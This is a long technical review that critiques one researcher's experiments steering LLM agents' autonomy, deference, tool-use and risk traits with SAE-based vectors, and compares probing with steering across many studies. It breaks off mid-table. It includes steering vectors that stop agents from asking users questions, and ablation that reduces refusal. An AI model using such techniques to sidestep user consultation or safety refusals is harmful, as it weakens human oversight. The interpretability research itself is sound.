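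Yap tested 36 conditions, some of which would look significant by luck, so he used a stricter threshold of 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. With 50 runs per condition, the t-statistic is about 5 times d, so an effect needs a d of roughly 0.66 to pass. The autonomy and deference effects pass, while the tool use effect, at 0.63, falls just short.

The deference result is odd because a positive multiplier should make the agent more deferential, yet the agent asked fewer questions and took more actions. Yap's definition of deference may explain this. It includes following instructions literally and not challenging them, and an agent that does this may have little reason to ask questions. The proxy counts asking questions as deferential, so such an agent could score as less deferential even if the vector worked as intended.

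### Three dose-response curves

The agents responded differently to each of these three vectors as Yap increased the steering strength. The table shows proactive calls per run when Yap steered every token and, in brackets, the share of runs with no tool calls.

| α | Autonomy | Tool-use eagerness | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.72 (52%) | 0.44 (58%) |
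| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.48 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) |
| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 4.00 (26%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | – | – |

The autonomy vector plateaus between α = 2 and α = 3, and at α = 5 the agent stops calling tools. The deference vector works only around α = 2 and collapses at α = 3. With the tool-use vector, more runs become inactive as α rises to 2, but at α = 3, in what Yap calls a phase transition, most runs are active again and the number of calls jumps.

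A few runs probably account for much of that jump. The average rose by 3.7 calls, but d was only 0.39, so the pooled standard deviation must be about 9.5, and the standard deviation of the steered runs about 13. With 200 proactive calls spread over 50 runs, a standard deviation that large requires at least one run with more than 45 calls. An agent stuck in a loop of web searches would produce this pattern, and the average of 4.00 would then be a poor guide to a typical run.

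At α = 1, the agent also asked more questions when steered with the autonomy vector, up from 1.04 to 1.46 per run. This increase could easily be chance (p = 0.21), but it occurred again when Yap steered only prefill. Weak steering may therefore make the agent use tools more in general, including the ask-user tool, and questions may disappear only under stronger steering.

Yap concludes that each trait needs its own multiplier. This is unsurprising because the vectors differ in length, but length doesn't explain all the differences in their effects. The autonomy push at α = 5 has a length of 53 and stops all tool calls, while the tool-use push at α = 3 is longer, at 72, and doesn't. The vectors also act at different layers, where a push of the same length may have different effects.

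Tool use can respond more smoothly to steering. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) computed a mean difference between prompts on which a model was more and less likely to start a tool call. They measured this likelihood from the model's own predictions rather than labelling prompts by their instructions. In all five models they tested, α = −2 reduced the call rate to zero, while α = 2 raised it to 82% in one model and 100% in the others. Steering too strongly also broke tool use in their experiments, where one model made malformed calls and two others invented tool names. If Yap's scoring ignored malformed calls, some runs listed as having no tool call may have contained failed attempts.

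### Which tools the agent used

The vectors also changed the mix of tools. These counts follow from Yap's percentages and totals, so they may be off by one.

| Condition | Questions | Web searches | Code runs | File operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Autonomy, every token, α = 2 | 6 | 49 | 53 | 3 | 111 |
| Tool use, every token, α = 3 | 13 | 187 | 11 | 2 | 213 |
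| Deference, prefill only, α = 2 | 14 | 55 | 13 | 5 | 87 |

The change from no code runs to 53 is the clearest sign that the autonomy vector does more than suppress questions, because an agent that had only lost the ability to ask would have little reason to start running code. Yap interprets the three mixes as different behavioural modes, with autonomy leading to code, tool-use eagerness to compulsive searching, and deference to a balanced set of tools.

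The three conditions differ in steering strength and in which tokens were steered, so the mixes of tools used may partly reflect those settings. A single run with dozens of searches would also noticeably change the tool-use row. Yap could check both by comparing the share of runs that use each tool at several steering strengths.

Work on other models suggests that whether to call a tool and which one to call are partly separate decisions. When Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B to call tools more often, it still sent factual questions to the search tool, nearly all arithmetic to the calculator and 90% of its calls on string and date tasks to Python. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes separate directions for individual tools, which switched the call to a chosen tool in 56–78% of held-out tool pairs, depending on the model. Yap's vectors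 could easily mix both kinds of direction, since the prompts did not separate them.

### Risk calibration against tool use

Yap's probes for risk calibration and tool-use eagerness read the same SAE at layer 21, predict their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), and have vectors of similar length (22.45 and 23.84). Yet Yap reports that only the tool-use vector steered the agent, with a d of 0.39 for proactive calls, compared with 0.00 at best for risk calibration. Yap concludes that the risk direction is epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies bold or cautious behaviour without causing it.

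The comparison controls for layer, SAE, accuracy and vector length, which few alternative explanations survive. But the difference in steering that it is meant to explain is uncertain. With 50 runs in each group, the standard error of a small d is

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

The 95% interval for the tool-use result is therefore about −0.01 to 0.79, which includes zero. The standard error of the difference between the two vectors' effects is between 0.2 and 0.28, depending on how much of the noise cancels because both effects are measured against the same baseline. A difference of 0.39 is only 1.4 to 2 standard errors.

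The tool-use vector looks better at α = 2, where its d is 0.63 and distinguishable from zero. But the risk vector looks better there too. Its d on the tool-use proxy is 0.26 in Yap's table of cross-trait effects, which contradicts the statement that its best value is 0.00. For autonomy, tool use and deference, the table agrees with the dose-response results to within 0.01, a difference that could come from dividing by 49 instead of 50 in the standard deviation. The proxy is therefore almost certainly the same count of proactive calls used in those results, and one of the two figures for risk calibration must be wrong or refer to something else.

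At α = 2, the gap between the two vectors is 0.62 − 0.26 = 0.36, or 1.3 to 1.8 standard errors. Yap would need about 120 runs per vector to detect a true gap of this size with 80% probability. Because every condition used the same 50 scenarios, comparing the vectors scenario by scenario could reduce that number.

"Causally inert" is too strong a description of the risk vector, even if the tool-use vector does produce more proactive calls. The risk vector raised the risk proxy by 0.40 (p < 0.05) and, judging by its effect on the autonomy proxy, eliminated questions to the user in all 50 runs. These effects may have come from disrupting the agent rather than making it bolder.

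Yap also points out that the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.065, so they can't be two versions of the same direction. But almost any two unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs lie between −0.043 and 0.043. Yap's pair is slightly more opposed than most random pairs. The low cosine doesn't show that the probe found a real representation of risk, because a direction fitted to noise would also be nearly perpendicular to the tool-use vector.

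The risk-calibration result is too uncertain to clearly demonstrate Yap's general point that a high R² doesn't guarantee successful steering. The point is still plausible, and *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found no relationship between probe AUROC and steering effect across four types of cue.

### Do the five traits share one axis?

Yap looked for five separate behavioural directions and concluded that all five vectors mainly move the agent along one axis, between deferring to the user and acting independently. The evidence is a table of each vector's effect on each proxy, measured in d, with steering applied at α = 2 on every token.

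| Proxy | Autonomy vector | Deference vector | Tool-use vector | Risk vector | Persistence vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.52 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.49 | −0.52 |

Every vector raises the autonomy proxy, and the persistence and risk vectors raise it more than the autonomy vector does. The identical values of 1.29 suggest a ceiling. Suppose the proxy is 1 for any run without a question and 0 otherwise, and 27 of the 50 baseline runs contained no question. The baseline average is then 0.54, with a variance of

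0.54 × 0.46 × 50/49 = 0.2535

If no steered run contains a question, the steered average is 1 and the variance is 0. The pooled standard deviation is √(0.2535/2), or 0.356, which gives

d = (1 − 0.54) / 0.356 = 1.29

No other whole number of baseline runs gives 1.29. The same baseline reproduces the table's other three autonomy values exactly if the agent asked no question in 46 runs under the autonomy vector, 42 under the tool-use vector and 39 under the deference vector. The persistence and risk vectors therefore seem to have reached the proxy's maximum score simply because the agent never used the ask-user tool.

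The proxy also counts a run with no tool calls as autonomous. At α = 5, the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls in all 50 runs, so the result would be the same 1.29 for an agent that never acted. The agent might have answered from memory, asked its question in ordinary text or written nonsense, and all three would count as full autonomy.

Combining the inferred counts with the published shares of runs without a tool call gives a better picture.

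| Condition, every token | Asked the user | Called no tool | Used only other tools | d on the autonomy proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23 | 19 | 8 | – |
| Autonomy, α = 2 | 4 | 15 | 31 | 0.94 |
| Deference, α = 2 | 11 | 23 | 16 | 0.52 |
| Tool use, α = 2 | 8 | 29 | 13 | 0.68 |
| Autonomy, α = 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.29 |

With the autonomy vector at α = 2, the number of runs in which the agent acted without asking rose from 8 to 31, an increase far too large to be chance. With the tool-use vector, that number rose only from 8 to 13, which is well within chance. The tool-use vector also reduced the number of runs containing a question by 15, but runs without any tool call rose by 10, so most of the apparent gain in autonomy was inactivity. The deference vector raised the number of runs in which the agent acted without asking from 8 to 16, which is borderline evidence of an effect.

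Yap also cites a specificity ratio as evidence for the single axis. The ratio divides a vector's effect on its own proxy by its largest effect on any other proxy, and no vector scores above 1. But the autonomy and deference proxies always change by equal and opposite amounts, so the vectors for those two traits could not have exceeded 1.

The tool-use and risk proxies provide better evidence for a common effect, because an inactive agent gets no credit for proactive calls. All five vectors raised both proxies. On the tool-use proxy, the autonomy, deference and tool-use vectors had effects of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.62, each significant at the 1% level. The other two effects, about 0.25, could be chance. On the risk proxy, all five effects were between 0.40 and 0.94 and individually significant at the 5% level. So at least three vectors trained on different traits made the agent more active, which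 is hard to explain if each controls only its own trait.

Every cell in the table uses the same 50 baseline runs, so these results are not fully independent. If the baseline agent happened to be unusually passive, all the effects would be too large. The risk proxy also comes from tool calls, so it may rise whenever the agent does more of anything.

A shared effect might also come from pushing the activations hard in almost any direction. Yap did not rule this out by adding random vectors of the same length. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) included this control in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, where they steered Qwen3-8B with a vector that controls tool calls. On requests without an explicit instruction to act, subtracting the vector at 1.5 times its normal strength suppressed all tool calls, while a random vector of the same length suppressed 16.2% of them. Many of Yap's pushes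 may be far stronger relative to the activations, so a random vector could plausibly suppress many questions, though it seems less likely to make an agent start running code.

Negative multipliers would provide another test. If the autonomy vector moves the agent from asking towards acting, subtracting it should make the agent ask more questions, but if the vector merely disrupts the agent, it should reduce questions whether it is added or subtracted. Yap's dose-response tables include only positive multipliers.

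Yap's five vectors are nearly perpendicular, but their overlapping effects could still come from a single direction in activation space. Yap infers from the vectors' near-perpendicularity that the shared axis isn't a single direction, which doesn't follow. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet both push equally far along (1, 0). Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of up to 1/√5, or 0.45, with the same direction, so all five could act through it if later layers respond strongly to it. Most of Yap's vectors also enter at different layers, which makes their cosines even harder to interpret.

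Yap acknowledges that the autonomy and deference proxies are opposites by construction, that all five proxies come from tool calls, and that scoring the fifteen sub-behaviours separately might reveal differences the proxies miss. Yap also leaves open whether the single axis is a property of the model or an artefact of the scoring. That is fair, but Yap is more confident when concluding that the five traits "collapse onto a single dominant agency axis".

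### Steering only while the agent writes

Yap also compared steering only during prefill with steering only during decode. The table shows the results for the autonomy vector.

| Tokens steered | α | Questions per run | Proactive calls per run | d, proactive calls | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.04 | 0.30 | – | 38% |
| Decode only | 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 38% |
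| Decode only | 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 38% |
| Prefill only | 2 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 42% |
| Every token | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 1.01 | 30% |
| Prefill only | 3 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 72% |
| Every token | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 1.04 | 36% |

Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting during prefill and stores the decision in the running summaries of its Gated DeltaNet layers, which then guide the generated text. The results do show that the same vector works much better when it also affects the input tokens. At α = 2, the 95% interval for the effect of decode-only steering is about −0.37 to 0.41, which rules out an effect as large as the 1.01 from steering every token, but not a moderate one. Questions fell by 0.30 per run, though this could be chance.

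Yap tested decode-only steering with one vector at two strengths, so it might work at α = 3 or with the tool-use vector. Steering the generated tokens did have an effect when Yap also steered prefill. At α = 3, steering every token led to three times as many proactive calls as steering prefill alone, and the difference in d was 0.74, or at least 2.5 standard errors. If prefill completely determined the behaviour, steering the generated tokens would have added nothing. Perhaps the agent needs continued steering to carry out a decision that prefill has already influenced.

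Yap cites deference as further support because its vector did better with prefill-only steering (0.80) than with steering on every token (0.76), but this difference is much smaller than the standard error. For tool-use eagerness at α = 2, prefill-only steering gave a d of 0.19, compared with 0.63 for steering on every token.

A simpler explanation for the weak effect of decode-only steering is that it starts too late. The model predicts its first output token from the activation at the last prompt token, which is part of prefill. Decode-only steering begins when the model processes that first output token to predict the second. If the first token commits the model to a tool call or a text answer, steering can no longer change that choice.

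Gong and colleagues showed that this position can control the decision in Qwen3-8B, which has ordinary attention layers throughout. In the mode without written reasoning, the model starts every tool call with a special token. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", so that the model called a tool for one and answered in text for the other. They then averaged the difference in activations at the last prompt token over 300 pairs. Adding this vector at layer 24, at that token alone, made the model start a tool call on every held-out request of the "discuss" type, and subtracting it prevented tool calls on the "write" type.

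The vector also worked in the middle of long customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools. Adding it produced a tool call on 70% of turns that would have started with text, and subtracting it suppressed 37% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Every tool result brings a new prefill, so a decision made during prefill can still be made afresh at each step.

The first token can't fully explain Yap's results, because asking the user is also a tool call. If the agent's calls begin with a common marker, the choice between asking and searching first appears in the tool's name, which the model generates during decode. That choice may be determined earlier, since *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that activations before the call indicate which tool the model will choose. Steering a few later tokens might then be too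 weak to override the information still available from the prompt.

Early steering can also have a lasting effect in models without Gated DeltaNet layers. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models at the last prompt token alone, or at that token and the next four. On five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response and did less damage to the models' other abilities. It also influenced the format of a final answer after long reasoning. They don't know whether the model's internal state carries the effect forward or whether the first few words shape the rest of the response. They also didn't test steering that begins after the last prompt token, so their study has no equivalent of Yap's decode-only condition.

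Yap's explanation is still possible. A Gated DeltaNet layer updates its running summary S at each token t by

Sₜ = gₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ ⊗ (vₜ − gₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)

The gate g determines how much of the old summary the layer keeps, and β determines how strongly it writes the new token's value v under the key k. If a steering vector changes the keys and values during prefill, those changes enter the summary that the model starts generating from. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) deliberately changes this summary by adjusting β at selected prompt tokens but not at generated tokens.

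But Yap's model also has attention layers, and five of them are above layer 22, where the autonomy vector is added. These layers store keys and values for every prompt token, and steering during prefill changes those too. Steering could therefore have affected the agent's output through the attention layers, the running summaries, or both. To separate the two, an experimenter could process the same prompt with and without steering, then have the model generate text using the running summaries from one pass and the keys and values from the other. The last prompt token would need separate treatment, such as leaving it unsteered in both passes, so that the first output token doesn't decide the result.

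## Why a predictive direction may not steer

A predictive direction may have no effect for reasons other than adding the vector too late. The probe may have learned something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it, or it may have learned only to detect the instruction in the prompt. Its weights may mostly cancel noise. The model may use another direction or layer to make its choice, or the push may be so strong that the model stops working properly. Any of these could explain Yap's uncertain result for risk calibration, and each calls for a different remedy.

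### Signs of an outcome

A probe can predict an outcome from its early signs, even if changing those signs would not change the outcome. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Puzzle difficulty may explain some of this, but when the model gave one correct and one incorrect answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time.

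None of Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers with such signals worked, including steering along probe directions and running extra loops on puzzles that the probe marked as hard. The steering directions came from earlier probes on the same model, so the steering experiments did not directly test the probe with an AUROC of 0.758. Still, the failure is plausible, because a correct answer needs a series of inferences and a fixed vector can't supply the missing ones.

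A probe for persistence could similarly predict retries by detecting that a script has just failed. Steering along the probe's direction might then make the agent look for an error that doesn't exist, without making it more willing to retry.

### Latents that track the instruction

An experiment from August 2026 separated latents that track an instruction from those involved in the requested behaviour. The experimenter fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, on conversations whose system prompt contained five numbers, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. A neuroticism value of 0.94, for example, meant the assistant should sound anxious. The experimenter then varied the number and found SAE latents whose activity correlated with it at about 0.9.

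Amplifying these latents had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality, but steering with the mean difference between anxious and calm prompts did change it. At the four layers tested, the decoder directions of the number-tracking latents were about as close to that steering vector as expected by chance (0.91 to 1.18 times the chance level).

However, the fine-tuned model hardly followed the number. In 90 generated responses, the correlation between requested and expressed neuroticism was −0.015. If the number barely influences the model's behaviour, amplifying latents for the number can't be expected to do much either. The result might differ in a model that follows its instructions well.

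The experimenter also selected latents that differed between anxious and calm prompts. Eleven of the top 32 were among the 32 latents most aligned with the steering vector. Much of this overlap is unsurprising, because the latents and the vector came from the same kind of contrast. There is better evidence that a few latents matter, because a vector rebuilt from only its eight largest latents still changed neuroticism about 70% as much as the full vector did.

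Refusal was a counter-example to the separation between detection and steering. Subtracting a refusal vector cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 90%. Of the top 32 latents for detecting refusal, 13 were also among the top 32 for steering it. The experimenter suggests that a harmful request leads fairly directly to refusal, while the model has to interpret a number in several steps before the number can affect personality. Yap's prompts are in ordinary language, so a model may act on them more easily than on a numeric tag, but latents that represent their wording could still dominate the probe.

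One remedy is to choose latents by their effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad and colleagues define successful steering as a minimal change that adds or removes a concept while keeping the text coherent. To steer with a latent, they raise its value by a multiple of the largest latent value on the prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) summarises their result as showing that latents selected for their effect on the output are better for steering than latents selected for the input that activates them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) notes that a latent's label can describe when it is active rather than what it causes.

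Yap's Trait Association Score measures only how latents respond to prompts. An experimenter could instead amplify each latent slightly and record how much the probability of calling the ask-user tool changes. They would have to test the selected latents on new scenarios, because the best of 16,384 latents will look effective partly by luck.

### Weights that cancel noise

The weights that cancel noise in a probe add an unwanted push when the probe's direction is used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In each model, they tested 14 directions, ranging from a noise-cancelling probe to the plain mean difference, for both probing and steering.

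They studied truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between a true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the beginnings of restaurant and shop reviews and measured the odds of positive against negative words.

They compared all directions at the same level of side effect, K. K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and it is zero if steering doesn't change the probabilities. They allowed a K of between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and concept. This is a small effect, since changing a 50:50 choice between two words to 53:47 gives a divergence of 0.0018.

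Probing worked best when the ridge penalty λ was about equal to the average within-class variance. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives directions much closer to the mean difference. The table shows how strongly the direction at or near the best probe steered, relative to the mean difference. The probe and the steering used somewhat different texts in the main experiment, but the same format in the last column.

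| Concept | Model | AUROC of the best probe | Steering effect relative to the mean difference | The same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

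The value of 1.30 for Gemma is mainly due to a weak mean difference. The effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Even in this case, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

The mean difference was a poor probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89, so an experimenter who compared directions only by held-out accuracy would have rejected the better steering vector in most of these cases.

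Geometry explains much of the pattern. Suppose behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. If a probe direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference, only 30% of a push along the probe direction affects behaviour. The probe direction also disturbs unrelated text less, so the experimenter might push 1.3 times as hard for the same side effect, which gives 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 of the mean difference's effect. Across the 14 directions, predictions made this way correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The actual cosines near the best probes were between 0.25 and 0.46.

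The mean difference isn't always the best choice. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% larger effect on held-out reviews than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best probe and the best steering direction were separate in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered. In four of the 59, the ranges of near-best directions for probing and steering overlapped, so the separation was complete in 55. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it. Rotation reached the chosen side effect in four of six cases, and the separation held in all four.

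These experiments used raw activations and concepts that appear in a single answer. Sadeghi and Becker did not study agents or SAE latents, and they warn that their conclusions may not apply to the latents.

### A different layer or direction

A concept can be easy to detect in layers where steering has little effect. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B from the same study. At every layer, Sadeghi and Becker added the mean difference, scaled to one tenth of the activation's length. The two steering columns have different units, so values are comparable only within a column.

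| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC of the best probe | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC of the best probe | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Between layers 10 and 28, the AUROC for truthfulness fell by less than 0.01, but steering lost nearly all its effect. For sentiment, the steering effect almost quadrupled over the same layers. The best layer for steering therefore depends on the concept, and probe accuracy is little help in finding it.

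*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that a trained probe classified concepts in Gemma-2-2B with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. When steered from London towards Paris at layer 22 of 26, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but the same method at the middle layer changed nothing. Steering at the middle layer did affect refusal in a small Llama model.

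Yap injects the trait vectors between layers 15 and 23 of 40, where the SAEs had the highest average Trait Association Scores. These layers could be too early for some traits and too late for others. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes hundreds of concepts that seem impossible to steer but can be steered with vectors extracted from other tokens or layers.

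Even in the right layer, a steering vector can change what a probe measures without changing what the model does. In an example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering towards the concept "service" raised the share of service-related latents from 4.41% to 15.91%, while the text stayed much the same. The unsteered text already mentioned service, so steering could add little. Still, a higher probe score after steering does not by itself show that the behaviour changed.

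A direction that represents something consistently may also steer a model less strongly. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two kinds of vectors built from attention heads, concept vectors and function vectors. Concept vectors steered less strongly, but their effect was more stable when the researchers extracted them from French or multiple-choice prompts instead of open-ended English ones. An experimenter may have to choose between a strong effect in one prompt format and a moderate effect in many.

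### Too much force

For small pushes, the side effect K grows with the square of the steering strength, while the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to it. In Gemma-3-12B, a push of 10% of the activation's length had about 100 times the side effect of a 1% push.

This could explain why several of Yap's vectors stopped tool calls at high multipliers. It also means Sadeghi and Becker's results may not apply to such strong steering. They tested budgets from a quarter to four times their standard one, and even the largest of these is a small disturbance.

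Even at a suitable steering strength, opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out in the average. If steering makes an agent act alone 20 percentage points more often on coding tasks and 20 points less often on email tasks, the average change over equal numbers of both is zero.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that such variation is inherent in how models represent concepts. Because concepts overlap, the effect of a steering vector depends on the activation it is added to, and two vectors at nearly the same angle to a target direction can differ in how well they work on a given prompt. If this is right, no single cosine can fully predict steering, which is also a reason to check the results for each scenario before concluding that a direction has no effect.

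### When prediction does forecast steering

Billa forecasts steering with the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into token scores. Billa measures the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest score. A high share means that the concept is already in a form that would affect the output.

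Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models. For each concept, Billa compared the highest logit-lens score over all layers with the largest rise in the target token's probability from steering with a mean difference. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91. For continents, the highest score was about 0.7, and steering raised the target token's probability by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B.

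The correlation between scores and steering effects is partly trivial, because nearly all concepts with scores near zero also had effects near zero. Among concepts with scores above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. The concept of odd and even numbers had a moderate score of 0.27 but hardly responded to steering, because its vector did not point towards the word "odd". Steering also had little room to raise the probability of "she", which was already about 0.4.

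The careful matching of the 24 concepts seems to have mattered. Across five less uniform groups of tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18 and could easily be due to chance. Agentic traits differ from each other at least as much. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also reports vectors for whole tasks that steer a model even though the logit lens can't decode them. A low score should therefore not rule out steering.

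Something similar is possible for an agent whose tool calls begin with the tool's name. An experimenter could multiply the autonomy vector by the output matrix and check whether the vector lowers the score of the first token of the ask-user tool's name. This check is quick, but the many layers between the vector and the output may change the vector's effect.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) used one probe direction both to score and to steer a trait that resembles risk calibration. The agents, based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens of play money and a 50% chance of a larger reward. Without steering, they switched to the gamble when the reward reached about 125 tokens, although the two options have equal expected value at 100.

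Fan and colleagues labelled each trial by the agent's own choice and fitted a logistic regression to the raw activation at the last token. The probe classified 82% of held-out trials correctly. They then added or subtracted the probe's direction and searched for multipliers that moved the switching point to chosen values. They could place it anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. The search explains why the errors are so small, but it could work only because the agents responded smoothly and because adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects.

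It is less clear what the direction represents. Larger rewards lead to more gambles, so the probe could have learned the size of the reward instead of a preference for risk. Adding the direction might then make the model act as if every reward were larger, which would also lower the switching point. Testing the direction on risky decisions without a stated reward would help to distinguish these two explanations.

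The same researchers also tried to steer altruism, using labels from a game in which the agent accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens. They counted acceptance as altruistic, but a purely selfish player should also accept any positive offer. Their vector moved the acceptance threshold, which is good evidence that the vector affects this choice but not that it controls altruism.

Yap's risk probe has an implied accuracy of about 98%, much higher than 82%, yet the evidence that it steers is much weaker. A probe can reach a high held-out R² by recovering the prompt labels from any cue. Billa's score uses the model's own output matrix and has no fitted weights. Fan and colleagues took their labels from the choice they later tried to change, made at almost the same point in the text.

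Labels based on the model's own behaviour may narrow the gap between probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker found a hint of this when they built a direction for "unknown" from factual questions, labelling each question by whether any of the model's six answers was correct. The model had declined to answer most of the questions it never got right, so the direction largely captured a tendency to abstain. The table shows how much steering raised abstention on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently.

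| Model | Mean difference | Best probe | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 points | +32 points | +7 points |
| Qwen | +30 points | +28 points | +9 points |
| Gemma | +18 points | +18 points | +1 point |

In Qwen and Gemma, the probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference. The type of label may not fully explain this, because some of these probes used larger penalties, which also bring a direction closer to the mean difference. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training some autonomy probes on prompt labels and others on the agent's actions, with the same penalty λ, and comparing how well they steer.

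### Strong steering without the matching latents

A steering vector can also change behaviour strongly without resembling the representation of the concept it is named after. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, across five layers and four ways of making steering vectors. If a vector represents its concept, the concept's SAE latents should be among the vector's largest components.

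The concept's latents appeared among the top 20 components of the steering vectors in at most 0.4% of cases, a rate indistinguishable from chance in all 20 combinations of method and layer. The vectors Shukla computed analytically seemed to match some latents, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly perpendicular to the concept-specific latents.

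Shukla proposes Structural Specificity Testing, which checks whether a vector recovers the concept's latents more often than calibrated chance baselines. This usefully complements behavioural tests, but a vector can also fail because of the SAE. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that steering vectors differ from the activations SAEs are trained on and contain negative latent directions. If a vector consists of +0.5 times one latent's direction and −2 times another's, an encoder with a ReLU can keep only the smaller, positive part. The encoder also subtracts the average activation b, which is wrong for a vector that is itself a difference between activations.

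Yap's vectors partly avoid this problem because they are sums of decoder rows with known weights, so nobody has to recover the weights by encoding the vector. But knowing the components is not enough to tell which of them change the agent's behaviour. An experimenter could test this by building one vector from the permission latents and another from the formatting latents, then steering with each separately.

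### Sufficient or necessary

Adding a vector tests whether a push along a direction is sufficient to change behaviour. It doesn't test whether the model normally relies on that direction. Projection ablation tests this by removing the activation's component along the direction. If u has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (u · h)u

For h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3, so h′ is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Its dot product with u is zero, so a probe along u can no longer detect anything. If the behaviour depends on the component along u, removing that component should make the behaviour rarer.

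In April 2026, an independent experimenter tested detection, steering and ablation (which the experimenter calls "silencing") on refusal and sycophancy. The directions came from mean differences and logistic regressions. According to the experimenter, all of them steered the models, with more effect at higher strengths. The ablation results were mixed.

| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic regression direction |
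|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Less refusal | Less refusal |
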